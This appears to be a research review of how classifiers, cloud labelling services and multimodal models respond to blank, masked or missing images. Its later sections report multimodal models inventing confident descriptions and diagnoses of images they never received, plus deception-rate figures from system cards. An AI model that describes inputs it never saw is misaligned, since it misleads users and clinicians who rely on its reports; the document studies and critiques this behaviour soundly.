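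Retraining worked better on ImageNet. Adding 9,000 patterned images as a 1,001st class lowered the network's median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that such patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred on a website using the same drawing method, in the new class. It had apparently learned the general style of the drawing method, not just the particular images that had fooled the original network. This helps against similar patterns, but it gives no reason to expect that the network would also put a plain white square in the new class.

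Gupta and colleagues had mixed results with newer networks. Retraining ResNet-50 cut the median confidence for static from 79.51%, in a longer version of the search, to 2.60%. Retraining did not lower the transformer's confidence, which went from 99.49% to 99.95%. The black-canvas search still reached 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on the transformer after retraining. These figures come from 150,000 attempts per class instead of 50,000, so they show only that retraining did not stop a longer search, not that it made the networks easier to fool.

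### People can often guess the label

The search that produces fooling images sometimes finds features that distinguish a class without assembling them into an object. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their "starfish" image combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and that their "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background.

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could use these features too. They showed 48 of the patterned images to 200 people online, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other images. Participants guessed which label was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for chance, and tended to prefer AlexNet's label for 45 of the 48 images.

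Matching colours could explain some of this, since an orange blob is more like a bagel than a pinwheel. The second experiment therefore replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the image it labelled a bagel. People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the images. When another group saw all 48 labels at once, AlexNet's label was among the five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Results were similar when participants were asked what the picture was, with no mention of a machine.

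People could partly read even the static images. Participants saw a label and five photographs of the class, then picked the matching image from eight static ones. They chose each correct image more often than chance, and for six of the eight, their most common answer agreed with the machine's. Zhou and Firestone point out that, on close inspection, these images show a small object, often near the centre.

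In "Humans can decipher adversarial images", Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants really recognised the objects, and think it unlikely that people could have named them without a list of options. They compare the images to a cloud that a person can say looks like a dog while knowing that it is not one. A classifier with a closed label set can only choose "dog" or some other label. The experiments therefore help to explain which label a fooling image gets, but do much less to explain a score of 99%, because someone who prefers "bagel" to "pinwheel" has not said that the picture contains a bagel. A plain white image has no shapes to compare, so people would have only its colour to go on.

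### How few pixels of a photograph are enough

Another group of experiments started with real photographs and removed as much of each one as possible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues studied three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They use "overinterpretation" to mean that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

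Their method masks a pixel by replacing it with the average colour of the dataset. It tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one that lowers the network's confidence least, and repeats until every pixel is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order until the network is again at least 99% confident. The restored pixels, called a sufficient input subset, made up between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image on average, or about 22 to 26 pixels.

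Carter and colleagues then kept only the top 5% of pixels, about 51, in every test image. One of the networks, ResNet18, labelled 94.76% of these images correctly, compared with 95.17% of the complete ones, and all three networks were slightly more confident on average than on the complete images. Four people correctly classified 19.2% of a sample of the reduced images. Their accuracy rose to 68.2% when half the pixels were visible.

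When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the networks' accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing or from giving every image the same label. Of the images in the study, these are the most like an accidental, almost blank file, because each is a field of average colour with 51 scattered pixels from a photograph. Accuracy alone does not show whether the networks were confident in their labels.

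Carter and colleagues tested whether the selected pixels were a quirk of the network that chose them. They trained new networks from scratch on only the selected pixels and tested them on the selected pixels of new photographs. A new ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy, almost the same as a network trained on complete images. When they trained and tested on random 5% subsets of pixels instead, accuracy was 51.27%. They concluded that the selected pixels carry a real statistical signal that holds across the dataset, even though people can't see it.

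This control has a weakness, because the original network also chose which pixels to keep in the test photographs. That choice could reveal which label the network had predicted. The new network did about as well as the original, but it could have done so by learning to use those hints. Carter and colleagues partly guarded against this by selecting pixels for the predicted label rather than the true one, so the selection could not correct the original network's errors. The random subsets avoid the problem, and their 51% shows that a few scattered pixels do contain usable information, though much less than the main result suggests.

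The difference was smaller on ImageNet. Carter and colleagues report that the Inception v3 network reached 71.4% accuracy when trained and tested on a selected 10% of pixels, and 64.5% with a random 10%. Almost any small sample of an image's pixels therefore contained much of the signal. A network trained only on complete photographs could not use that signal, and scored 0.75% on the random samples. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show how little information can produce a confident label.

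In ImageNet images of traffic lights and street signs, the pixels that sufficed for 90% confidence were in the sky. In the "pizza" example, they were concentrated on the plate and the table. This agrees with the earlier evidence from aeroplanes and strips of sky.

Carter and colleagues also calibrated the CIFAR-10 networks, adjusting their confidence scores to better match their actual accuracy. The average subset then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image for ResNet18. For VGG16, it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence, down from 9,048. Calibration made near-certain scores rarer, but the remaining subsets were still not meaningful to people.

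Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, extended this kind of test to 15 ImageNet models from five families, including transformers with over a billion parameters. Their software divides a photograph into four regions, masks them in different combinations and checks which combinations keep the original label. It subdivides the useful regions and repeats the process from different starting divisions to rank the pixels. It then adds pixels to a masked image in that order until the original label returns. The result is an approximately minimal sufficient pixel set, because finding the true minimum would take too much computation.

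The sets of pixels that the models relied on averaged about 5% of the image for the largest EVA and ConvNeXt models, about 14% for ResNets, and between 23% and 25% for the older Inception models. Different models also relied on different parts of the same photograph. The average overlap between the best models of each family ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

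Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small pixel sets may be a sign of overfitting and call the large models "myopic". But EVA and ConvNeXt were also among the most accurate models, and a model that copes well with masked pictures will need fewer pixels to recover its answer, so the small sets may have another cause. Earlier tests of the same software found that its sets almost always overlap the object. If 5% of a photograph is kept in one piece, it may well show a recognisable part of the object, whereas Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels showed people very little.

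The two studies also used different criteria. Carter and colleagues held confidence fixed, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the original label rank first. With 1,000 classes, a label can rank first with a low score, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets have very low confidence. This difference may explain why Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for wrongly labelled images, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones. The 2025 results show that current large models can keep a label with 95% of the picture removed, but they are weaker evidence about near-certain scores.

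### When blanked-out regions become evidence

The experiments closest to giving a classifier an accidental blank image come from research on explaining classifiers' decisions. Researchers often test whether part of a photograph matters by blacking it out and checking whether the label changes. This works only if the network treats the black patch as missing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that networks often treat the patch as something in the picture.

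Researchers divided ImageNet photographs into 196 squares, each 16 × 16 pixels, and blacked out some of them. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm, but with random squares blacked out it labelled the same photograph "crossword puzzle". Other random selections of squares produced "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across 10,000 photographs, blacking out a random half of each shifted the labels towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of a photograph was blacked out, most of the new labels had little to do with what was still visible.

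Nobody had searched for these masks, so the results show the network's default behaviour. Filling the squares with the average colour or random colours produced much the same bias, while blurring them produced less. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs with half the squares blacked out greatly reduced the bias.

Jain and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a vision transformer, which handles a picture as separate squares, so they could leave some out entirely instead of painting them black. A small transformer, ViT-S, either kept the label "flatworm" or changed it to the related "sea slug", and its answers over the whole set did not drift towards mazes and cartons. This comparison changes both the network and the masking method. When the researchers gave the transformer blacked-out pixels, as they had with ResNet-50, it still did much better than the convolutional network, but not as well as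 when they left the squares out. Both the architecture and the method of removal therefore contributed. Only the blacked-out test applies to a blank file, because a black file supplies all its squares.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of the mask's colour from that of its shape. Blacking out random squares of a photograph hurt ResNet-50 more than blacking out the most important squares first. Averaged over all levels of masking, accuracy was 18% with random squares and 34% with the most important squares first. This suggests that lost information was not the main problem. Random squares form a pattern like a crossword grid, whereas the important regions tend to form one solid patch. Filling the squares with ImageNet's mean grey was somewhat less harmful than black, with accuracies of 24% and 37%.

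Colour also misled the network. When the bird in a photograph was blacked out, the network often labelled prairie grouse as "black grouse" and bee-eaters as "kite" or "vulture". The outline of a blacked-out pair of sunglasses helped the network to label it correctly. An entirely black image has no grid or outline to provide evidence of shape, so it leaves only the colour and whatever edge the padding creates at the border.

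Balasubramanian and Feizi also found a way to make a convolutional network ignore a masked region. At every layer, their method discards the values inside the region and extends the values along its edge a short way inwards, so that no artificial border forms. With this method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy without retraining when half the squares were removed. The method works only if someone specifies which pixels are missing, which nobody does for an accidental blank scan.

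Transformers also make these errors. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested ViT-B/16 on brain scans. It correctly labelled one complete scan "tumor", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset, even when they left the central area, where tumours were most likely to be, unmasked. In a two-way medical decision, this error is more dangerous than an obviously wrong label, such as "crossword puzzle" for a flatworm, because "healthy" looks like an ordinary result and nobody would notice the mistake.

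Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the network. They recalculated each logit as a weighted sum of all the original logits plus an offset, and fitted the weights so that masked scans received the labels the network had given the complete scans. This simple correction often worked as well as retraining, so they argue that the bias is largely a superficial distortion of the output and that the network still detects much of what remains visible.

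The correction works only if part of the image remains visible. The experiments masked at most 15/16 of each image. If the images were entirely black, every scan would produce the same logits, and no recalculation could distinguish between patients.

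## What commercial image-labelling services have returned

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies sell image labelling as a web service. A customer's program sends a picture and receives a list of labels with scores, but the customer cannot inspect the network that produces them. Published tests of these services with blank or single-pixel files are rare. Only one seems to report the labels and scores returned for an image with nothing in it, in a few lines of a paper about a different problem.

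### A single white pixel

In *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues studied how consistently the labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft behaved over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. They mention in passing that when they sent a single white pixel to one of the three, it returned labels such as "microwave oven", "text", "sky", "white" and "black", with scores from 51% to 95%.

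"White" is correct. "Sky" is possible, as "snow" or "fog" would be, but one pixel isn't enough evidence to give it a score above 50%. "Text" and "microwave oven" have no basis in the picture. "Black" contradicts "white", but it may appear because a picture without any hue resembles a black-and-white photograph.

The white pixel's five labels, each scored at 51% or more, add up to at least 255%, so the service must have scored them separately and could have returned an empty list. It could also return colours as labels. Its top label for one ordinary photograph in the study was "black", while the other two services returned "indoor" and a tie between "slide" and "toy". The service therefore gave the white pixel false labels when it could have returned an accurate one or none at all.

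Cummaudo and colleagues do not report which score went with which label. The highest score, 95%, may have been for "white", which is a correct label, and "microwave oven" could then have scored as low as 51%. They also do not say when they ran the test, what file format they used or whether they sent the pixel to the other two services. A result from one file shows that this failure can happen in a commercial product, but is not enough to estimate how often it does.

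A cut-off on the score might not have helped much. By the study's figures, 90% of ordinary requests to this service gave a top label scored at about 87% or more, so any cut-off strict enough to reject a label at 95% would also reject the labels on many real photographs. If the 95% belonged to "white", a cut-off of 90% might have left only the correct answer, but a customer could not have known that in advance.

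The paper refers to the services only as A, B and C, to avoid bias, and the pixel went to service A. Service A's labelling is called "Entity Detection", B's is "Image Tagging" and C's is "Detect Labels". Amazon's operation is named DetectLabels and Microsoft calls its labels tags, which leaves Google as service A. The 51% score also makes Amazon less likely. According to AWS's documentation page *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, Amazon's Rekognition service leaves out labels below 55% unless the customer sets another minimum, and Cummaudo and colleagues kept the default settings. But Amazon may have used a different default in 2018, so Google is only a likely candidate.

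Rekognition's default minimum confidence also filters out weak labels for a blank image. Customers who lower the minimum to catch faint objects in real photographs lose some of this protection.

Cummaudo and colleagues compare the white pixel to an empty file and recommend that services check every input first, returning an "insufficient information" error when an image contains too little information to label. They did not test two smaller labelling services, IBM Watson and Clarifai, and comparable results for these do not appear to have been published. No one seems to have published what the major services return for a series of plain colours either. Those results would help to distinguish explanations based on colour from those based on a network's offsets.

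### Plain images in moderation services

Moderation services check pictures for nudity, violence and other unwanted content. In November 2025 a developer reported in a forum thread, *Moderation API returns 500 errors for certain images*, that OpenAI's moderation model returned error 500 with no explanation for some pictures. The developer attached one of them and said that a completely white image would cause the same error.

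Error 500 is the standard web code for an unexpected server fault. A deliberate refusal would normally have a code in the 400s, which means that something is wrong with the request. The white image therefore probably made the service fail rather than triggering a rule against empty pictures.

A second developer reproduced the error with the attached picture. The error stopped after the developer enlarged the picture to 1024 × 1024 pixels and saved it as a PNG, but the developer could not tell whether the size or the format was responsible. Nobody in the thread reported repeating the test with a white image. Since the attached picture was evidently not blank, the two files may have shared some other property, such as size or encoding.

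In this direct test of a blank image, the service failed to answer rather than returning a false label. The failure can still lead to a wrong decision, because the first developer's program, posted in the thread, returns "false" both when the service flags a picture as harmful and when the service fails. Any part of the application that receives only this value would treat a plain white picture as forbidden content.

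In about 2022, another developer complained of false alarms from Amazon's video moderation, in a thread called *Stored video analysis gives Content Moderation result for anything with black background*. The developer gave no labels, scores or sample frames. Someone replied that Amazon knew of no such issue and asked the developer to open a support case, and the thread records no outcome. Frames with a black background usually also show an object, so even if the complaint was accurate, it concerned partly plain images. The complaint resembles Jain and colleagues' finding that networks treat black patches as part of the picture, but we can't check whether the cause was the same without the frames.

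### Sheep in empty landscapes

In March 2018 Janelle Shane reported on the blog AI Weirdness that Microsoft's Azure image service had captioned and tagged photographs of empty, grassy hillsides as containing sheep. Shane zoomed in on one photograph and checked every speck but found no sheep. A second was taken near sheep, but none were in the picture. Azure also tagged this wet, rainy scene "rainbow". It labelled every landscape of this type that Shane tried as containing sheep.

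Shane's explanation was that many of the training photographs labelled "sheep" also showed green, treeless hills, and that the network had learned to treat the hills as sheep. Image-recognition programs also often missed sheep in unusual places, which supports this explanation. They labelled sheep as cats indoors and as dogs when someone was holding them, and they labelled sheep painted orange as flowers. Shane used more than one program for these experiments, so some of the errors may not have been Azure's.

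Unlike a blank image, these photographs are full of grass, rock and cloud, which the network can misread as evidence for the object in the label, even though that object is absent. Shane also gave no scores. The case shows a commercial service treating background as evidence for an object, as Lapuschkin and colleagues found in the laboratory, where smooth blue strips counted as evidence for an aeroplane. This would matter for a plain image only if its colour alone were enough evidence for a label, and the hillside photographs don't show whether it is.

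### Photographs with added noise

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested Google's public demonstration site on 7 April 2017. They used impulse noise, which changes a randomly chosen share of a picture's colour values to 0 or 255. They increased the noise in each photograph in steps of 5% until all the labels were unrelated to the original ones.

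The top label for a picture of a teapot changed to "Biology" at 10% noise, and the one for an aeroplane changed to "Bird" at 20%. A third picture's top label changed from "Property" to "Ecosystem" at 15%. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, changing the top label took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. People could still easily recognise the objects.

The service gave one photograph of a gazelle eight labels with scores between 83% and 92%, including "Mammal", "Gazelle" and "Wildlife". With 10% noise added, it returned only four: "Ecosystem" at 84%, "Leaf" at 65%, "Forest" at 64% and "Flower" at 57%. This drop in confidence and number of labels is roughly what Kang and colleagues' account of networks falling back on a guess would suggest, but the top score was still high enough to pass many cut-offs. Leaves and forests have fine, irregular texture, so the specks may have counted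 as evidence for them.

When images were noisy enough, the service's labelling function returned a different label, but its face and text detection returned nothing. Hosseini and colleagues found that the service stopped detecting faces in photographs at about 24% noise on average, and that it found no text in a picture of text at 35% noise. Both results were wrong, because people could still see the faces and read the words, but a program that looks for one kind of thing can return nothing when it doesn't find it.

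The noisy photographs differ more from a blank image than any of the other cases. At 14.25% noise, more than 85% of the colour values are unchanged, and the rest add contrast and detail that a blank image lacks. Filtering out the noise before sending the picture mostly restored the original labels, which was possible only because the information was still there. The experiment is evidence that Google's service in 2017 would return an unrelated label with a fairly high score when it failed to recognise an object, but it doesn't show what label or score the service would return for a picture with no object in it.

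### Services change without notice

A white pixel sent to the same service today may be labelled by a different model from the one used in 2018 or 2019. Cummaudo and colleagues wrote *Losing Confidence in Quality* mainly to measure such changes. They repeatedly sent the same collections of 30, 1,650 and 5,000 pictures to the three services. Service A's top label changed for 16.19% of the 1,650 pictures and 5.85% of the 5,000. When the top label stayed the same, its score usually changed by less than a millionth, which they attributed to statistical noise. Most top labels were stable, but customers had no warning of which ones would change.

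In a follow-up, *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020) sent 6,680 pictures to one unnamed service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019 and compared the first and last responses. The responses had changed for 331 pictures, or about 5%. Across those pictures, 1,334 labels had appeared, 1,127 had disappeared, and 1,054 had changed in score by more than 0.01. The service's web address and version stayed the same, and its release notes gave customers little help.

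Some of the top labels changed like this:

| November 2018 | Score | March 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural foods | 0.956 | granny smith | 0.986 |
| skiing | 0.937 | snow | 0.982 |
| neighbourhood | 0.925 | blue | 0.927 |
| window | 0.559 | water transportation | 0.984 |

"Granny smith" is a more specific label than "natural foods". But the most common kind of change, in 191 of the 331 pictures, was a switch to a different aspect of the picture, such as from "neighbourhood" to "blue". The same kind of switch could happen with a white pixel. A service that once returned "microwave oven" might now put "white" first, or the reverse, even if nobody announced a change in how it handles blank images.

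An update can also replace labels with an error. West (2018) reported in July of that year, in *Document text detection returning "bad image data" on image without text*, that Google's service had begun to reject a PNG file it had accepted days earlier. A Google employee replied that the company had recently added a safety limit. The picture was so dense in dots and boxes, some of which the service took for text, that processing it had strained Google's systems. West found it hard to know how a program should respond to "bad image data", because the message could equally have meant that West's own software had damaged the file. A blank image is the opposite of a dense one, but the same message would be just as hard to interpret. In 2020 another customer reported the same problem with a picture that Google's support staff said was not dense at all and might have failed for a different reason.

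Clarifai lets customers specify a model version and otherwise uses the latest, so a customer could in principle repeat a blank-image test on the same version for as long as the company keeps it available. Google has offered a choice between "builtin/stable", the default, and "builtin/latest". Neither name identifies a model from a particular date, so a customer can't use them to request the model used in 2018.

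Two tests of the same picture may give different results, even on the same day. AWS warns that Rekognition resizes pictures internally to suit each model, and that the results can depend on the original resolution. A one-pixel white file and a large white scan might therefore get different labels from Rekognition, although ResNet-50's usual preprocessing would make them identical. In *Inaccurate Captions Computer Vision API* (February 2025), Henderson complained that Microsoft's service captioned a picture inaccurately when a program sent it, but accurately in Vision Studio, Microsoft's own web tool. A useful report of a blank-image test would need to include the exact file, the date, the settings and how the tester sent the file.

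### What a score means

The same score can mean different things in different services. In the 2019 study, Cummaudo and colleagues found that all three services agreed on the top label for only 2.7% to 4.7% of the pictures in each collection. Even when the services agreed on a label, their scores could differ widely. All three labelled one photograph "food", with scores of 94.93%, 84.32% and 41.39%, so a cut-off of 50% would have accepted the label from two services and rejected it from the third. The white pixel's range of 51% to 95% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how service A's scores relate to its accuracy.

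Customers have found these numbers confusing. *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2020) examined questions about such services on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. One developer wrote that it was "not so clear to me what 'score' actually means". Another asked whether Google had published its full list of labels and whether the list had any structure, such as "food" including "produce". Without such a list, a customer can't tell whether a service has a label for blank pictures or one for "white".

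The companies' documentation did not fill some of these gaps. Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements of API Documentation*, listed 34 features of good documentation drawn from 21 earlier works, asked 104 developers how much they valued them, and checked the documentation of Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's services against the list. They concluded that the companies did not adequately explain how the services' behaviour could vary and change. Microsoft defines confidence as an estimate of a tag's likelihood. That is clear enough for a photograph of a dog, but a customer would still need to know which pictures the company used to check the estimate, and whether any were blank.

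Customers can detect changes in a service's output themselves. In their study of changing services, Cummaudo and colleagues built a program that sits between a customer's application and the labelling service. The customer supplies a set of test pictures with known labels, and the program sends them to the service on a schedule. If the labels or scores have shifted by more than a chosen amount, the program blocks further requests and returns an error that identifies the change. In their test, the limits were three labels added or dropped and a change in score of 0.01.

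The program compares a service's answers with its past answers, so it would not flag "microwave oven" for a white pixel if the service had always returned that label. But a customer could add a white pixel, a black frame and an empty scan to the test set, check whether the first answers are acceptable, and then get a warning if they change. Checking more often could catch a new wrong label sooner, but it costs more because the companies charge for each request.

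## Multimodal models asked about a blank or missing image

Unlike a classifier with a fixed set of labels, a multimodal model can reply that a picture is plain white or that there is no picture. But it also receives a question, which often suggests what the picture should show. Someone who asks "Which rib is broken in this X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray and it shows a broken rib. A model that has learned from large amounts of medical text can write a plausible answer without any picture.

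Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, describe the standard design of these models. A network called a vision encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a learned conversion step puts them into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes these "image tokens" together with the question and writes the answer. A picture can fail to inform that answer in three ways:

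- The user attaches no image, so the language model receives only the question.
- The user attaches a blank image. The encoder produces tokens as usual, and they represent a uniform surface. "The picture is white" is then a correct answer, and "there is no picture" is wrong.
- The user attaches an unreadable image. It may be a photograph too blurred to make out, which still provides some weak evidence, or a damaged file that the software cannot decode. If the application ignores the decoding error and sends the question anyway, the model receives the same input as if the user had attached nothing.

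A model could handle missing images well and blank ones badly, or the reverse. When an image is missing, the model receives no image tokens and can learn to respond to their absence. A blank image does supply tokens, so the model has to represent correctly that they show nothing. Most available measurements cover only missing images.

### Questions about images that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0, with 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, bird species, licence plates and circuit diagrams. Every question is about an image, but the researchers sent the questions without images and gave no hint that anything was missing. When a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the image.

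The tested models were from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they gave a confident answer about the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd and transcribed a Texas licence plate, though it had received neither image. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical detail that fit its answer.

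GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and any reply that did neither counted as a "mirage". The count could include replies that answered from general knowledge without describing a picture. Each category had only ten questions, so one reply changes its rate by ten percentage points. The examples leave little doubt that the behaviour is real and common, but the exact percentages depend on this counting method.

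The rates also depend on the instructions. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a common type of evaluation prompt, which told the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The instruction seems to have served as further confirmation that an image was there, instead of drawing attention to the missing evidence.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question also sharply raised the rates at which models answered without noting that the image was missing. Models had noted this more often in the companies' own chat applications than through the API, but the added line removed most of that advantage. Applications often build prompts from templates, so a line like this could remain in the prompt after an upload fails.

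### Invented diagnoses

To see what the models invent, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five types of image: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart tracings, pathology slides and pictures of moles.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis found" were among the most frequent results. The second category included refusals, empty replies and replies that noted the missing image. Diseases together outnumbered both categories and included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

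Asadi and colleagues describe this as a bias towards disease. Another possible explanation is that the model fell back on frequencies in its training data, as Kang and colleagues found for image classifiers. People who send a picture of a mole and ask for a diagnosis are more likely than average to have something wrong with them, and medical texts usually discuss an image because it shows a disease. A guess of "melanoma" might then reflect what usually follows such a request. The reply would still be unacceptable, because it presents a guess based on the wording as something visible on the patient's skin.

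The test covered one model and used a prompt that required a diagnosis, so it doesn't show how often patients would receive a false alarm. False reassurance is also possible. When GPT-5 received a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, it wrote a structured report that listed no acute abnormality. A doctor would have little reason to question that report, or the "healthy" label that Sridhar and colleagues obtained by masking brain scans.

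### Have the rates fallen?

OpenAI had already tried to reduce this behaviour in 2025. It tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with the model, the company removed important content from users' requests during training, such as the image a question was about, and rewarded the model for saying that it could not complete the task. The test closely resembled this training, so the drop to 9% shows that training can change the behaviour, but not that the improvement extends to other kinds of question.

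The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the CharXiv test by how strictly the prompt limits the form of the answer.

| Model | August 2025 test | Strict answer format | Lenient answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to prompts such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 followed the format more strictly than its predecessor did, and an integer cannot express that the chart is missing. Such a prompt in effect turns a multimodal model into a classifier with a fixed set of labels. An answer format that allows "cannot tell" would avoid this conflict but would not solve the whole problem, because GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was lenient, compared with 34.1% for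 GPT-5.1.

By OpenAI's count, the rate of deceptive replies in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two versions. A model can therefore become more honest overall while getting worse at handling missing images, so a general honesty score is a poor substitute for a missing-image test.

GPT-5's 9% is also hard to compare with the average of over 60% on Phantom-0. OpenAI asked only about charts and tested the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. Asadi and colleagues asked about many kinds of images and included versions with little or no reasoning. The two groups also judged the replies differently.

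Anthropic runs a broader test of what it calls "input hallucinations". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, defines these as cases where a model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs. On prompts that referred to missing material, Anthropic reported honesty rates of 93.8% for Mythos Preview and 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures don't isolate images, because the prompts also covered other missing attachments and unfilled templates.

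OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less additional context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. OpenAI lists as a weakness that GPT-5.4 was worse at seeking context when information might be missing. This result does not measure how the model handles missing images, but it shows the same kind of failure to ask.

The rates fell sharply between o3 and GPT-5 and then rose again, by an amount that depended on the answer format. The low figures for Anthropic's models are encouraging, but they come from a different test. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and a later version may not handle a missing image better than an earlier one.

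### Correct answers without the picture

Models can also answer many visual questions correctly without the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed the images or video frames from six benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for comparing models. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Gemini models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

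Part of this is luck, since a random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time. The table shows three models' accuracy with and without images on three of the benchmarks, calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Blind guess | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
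| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 76.0% to 47.9% when the image was blank or missing, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 25% expected from random guessing leaves scores of 51.0 and 22.9 points, which reduces the share kept to 45%. That is still high for a test of vision.

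The results for Gemini 3 Pro also don't fit one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the extra accuracy gained from adding them. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a different run. On these figures, the newer Gemini model depended on the images considerably more than the older one.

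The prompts for these three benchmarks required exactly one answer, so a correct choice alone does not show that a model treated the image as present. The model's written reasoning is better evidence. Asadi and colleagues found that the models often described an image that would justify the chosen answer, instead of mentioning the clue in the question that might have led them to it.

A model can score well on an image benchmark using only clues in the text. The researchers took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how that benchmark's questions and answers were written, so its score is little evidence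 that it would help a patient.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table when the prompt stated that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with this warning in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways, one cautious and one that draws on hidden patterns as if an image were present. But the prompt with the warning also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the different wording could account for some of the change.

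To make benchmarks a better test of vision, the researchers propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of the three benchmarks. Lucky guesses inflate these figures too, and many of the deleted questions may well have needed the image. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58% of questions with four options (1 − 0.75³) and 49% of questions with five.

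### Is a mirage different from a hallucination?

"Hallucination" usually means a false or unsupported statement by a language model. Asadi and colleagues reserve the word for details that a model makes up within a valid situation, such as an extra object in a photograph the user attached. In a mirage, the situation is false, because the model describes an input it never received and bases the rest of the conversation on it. They also note that a mirage can lead to a correct answer.

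If a model describes an X-ray it was never given and happens to name the patient's actual disease, checking the diagnosis would reveal nothing wrong, so the only way to find the error is to check whether there was an X-ray.

The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. One example given of an ordinary hallucination is a made-up citation in an essay, but a model that invents a scientific paper and then summarises its findings has also described a source that does not exist and built on that description.

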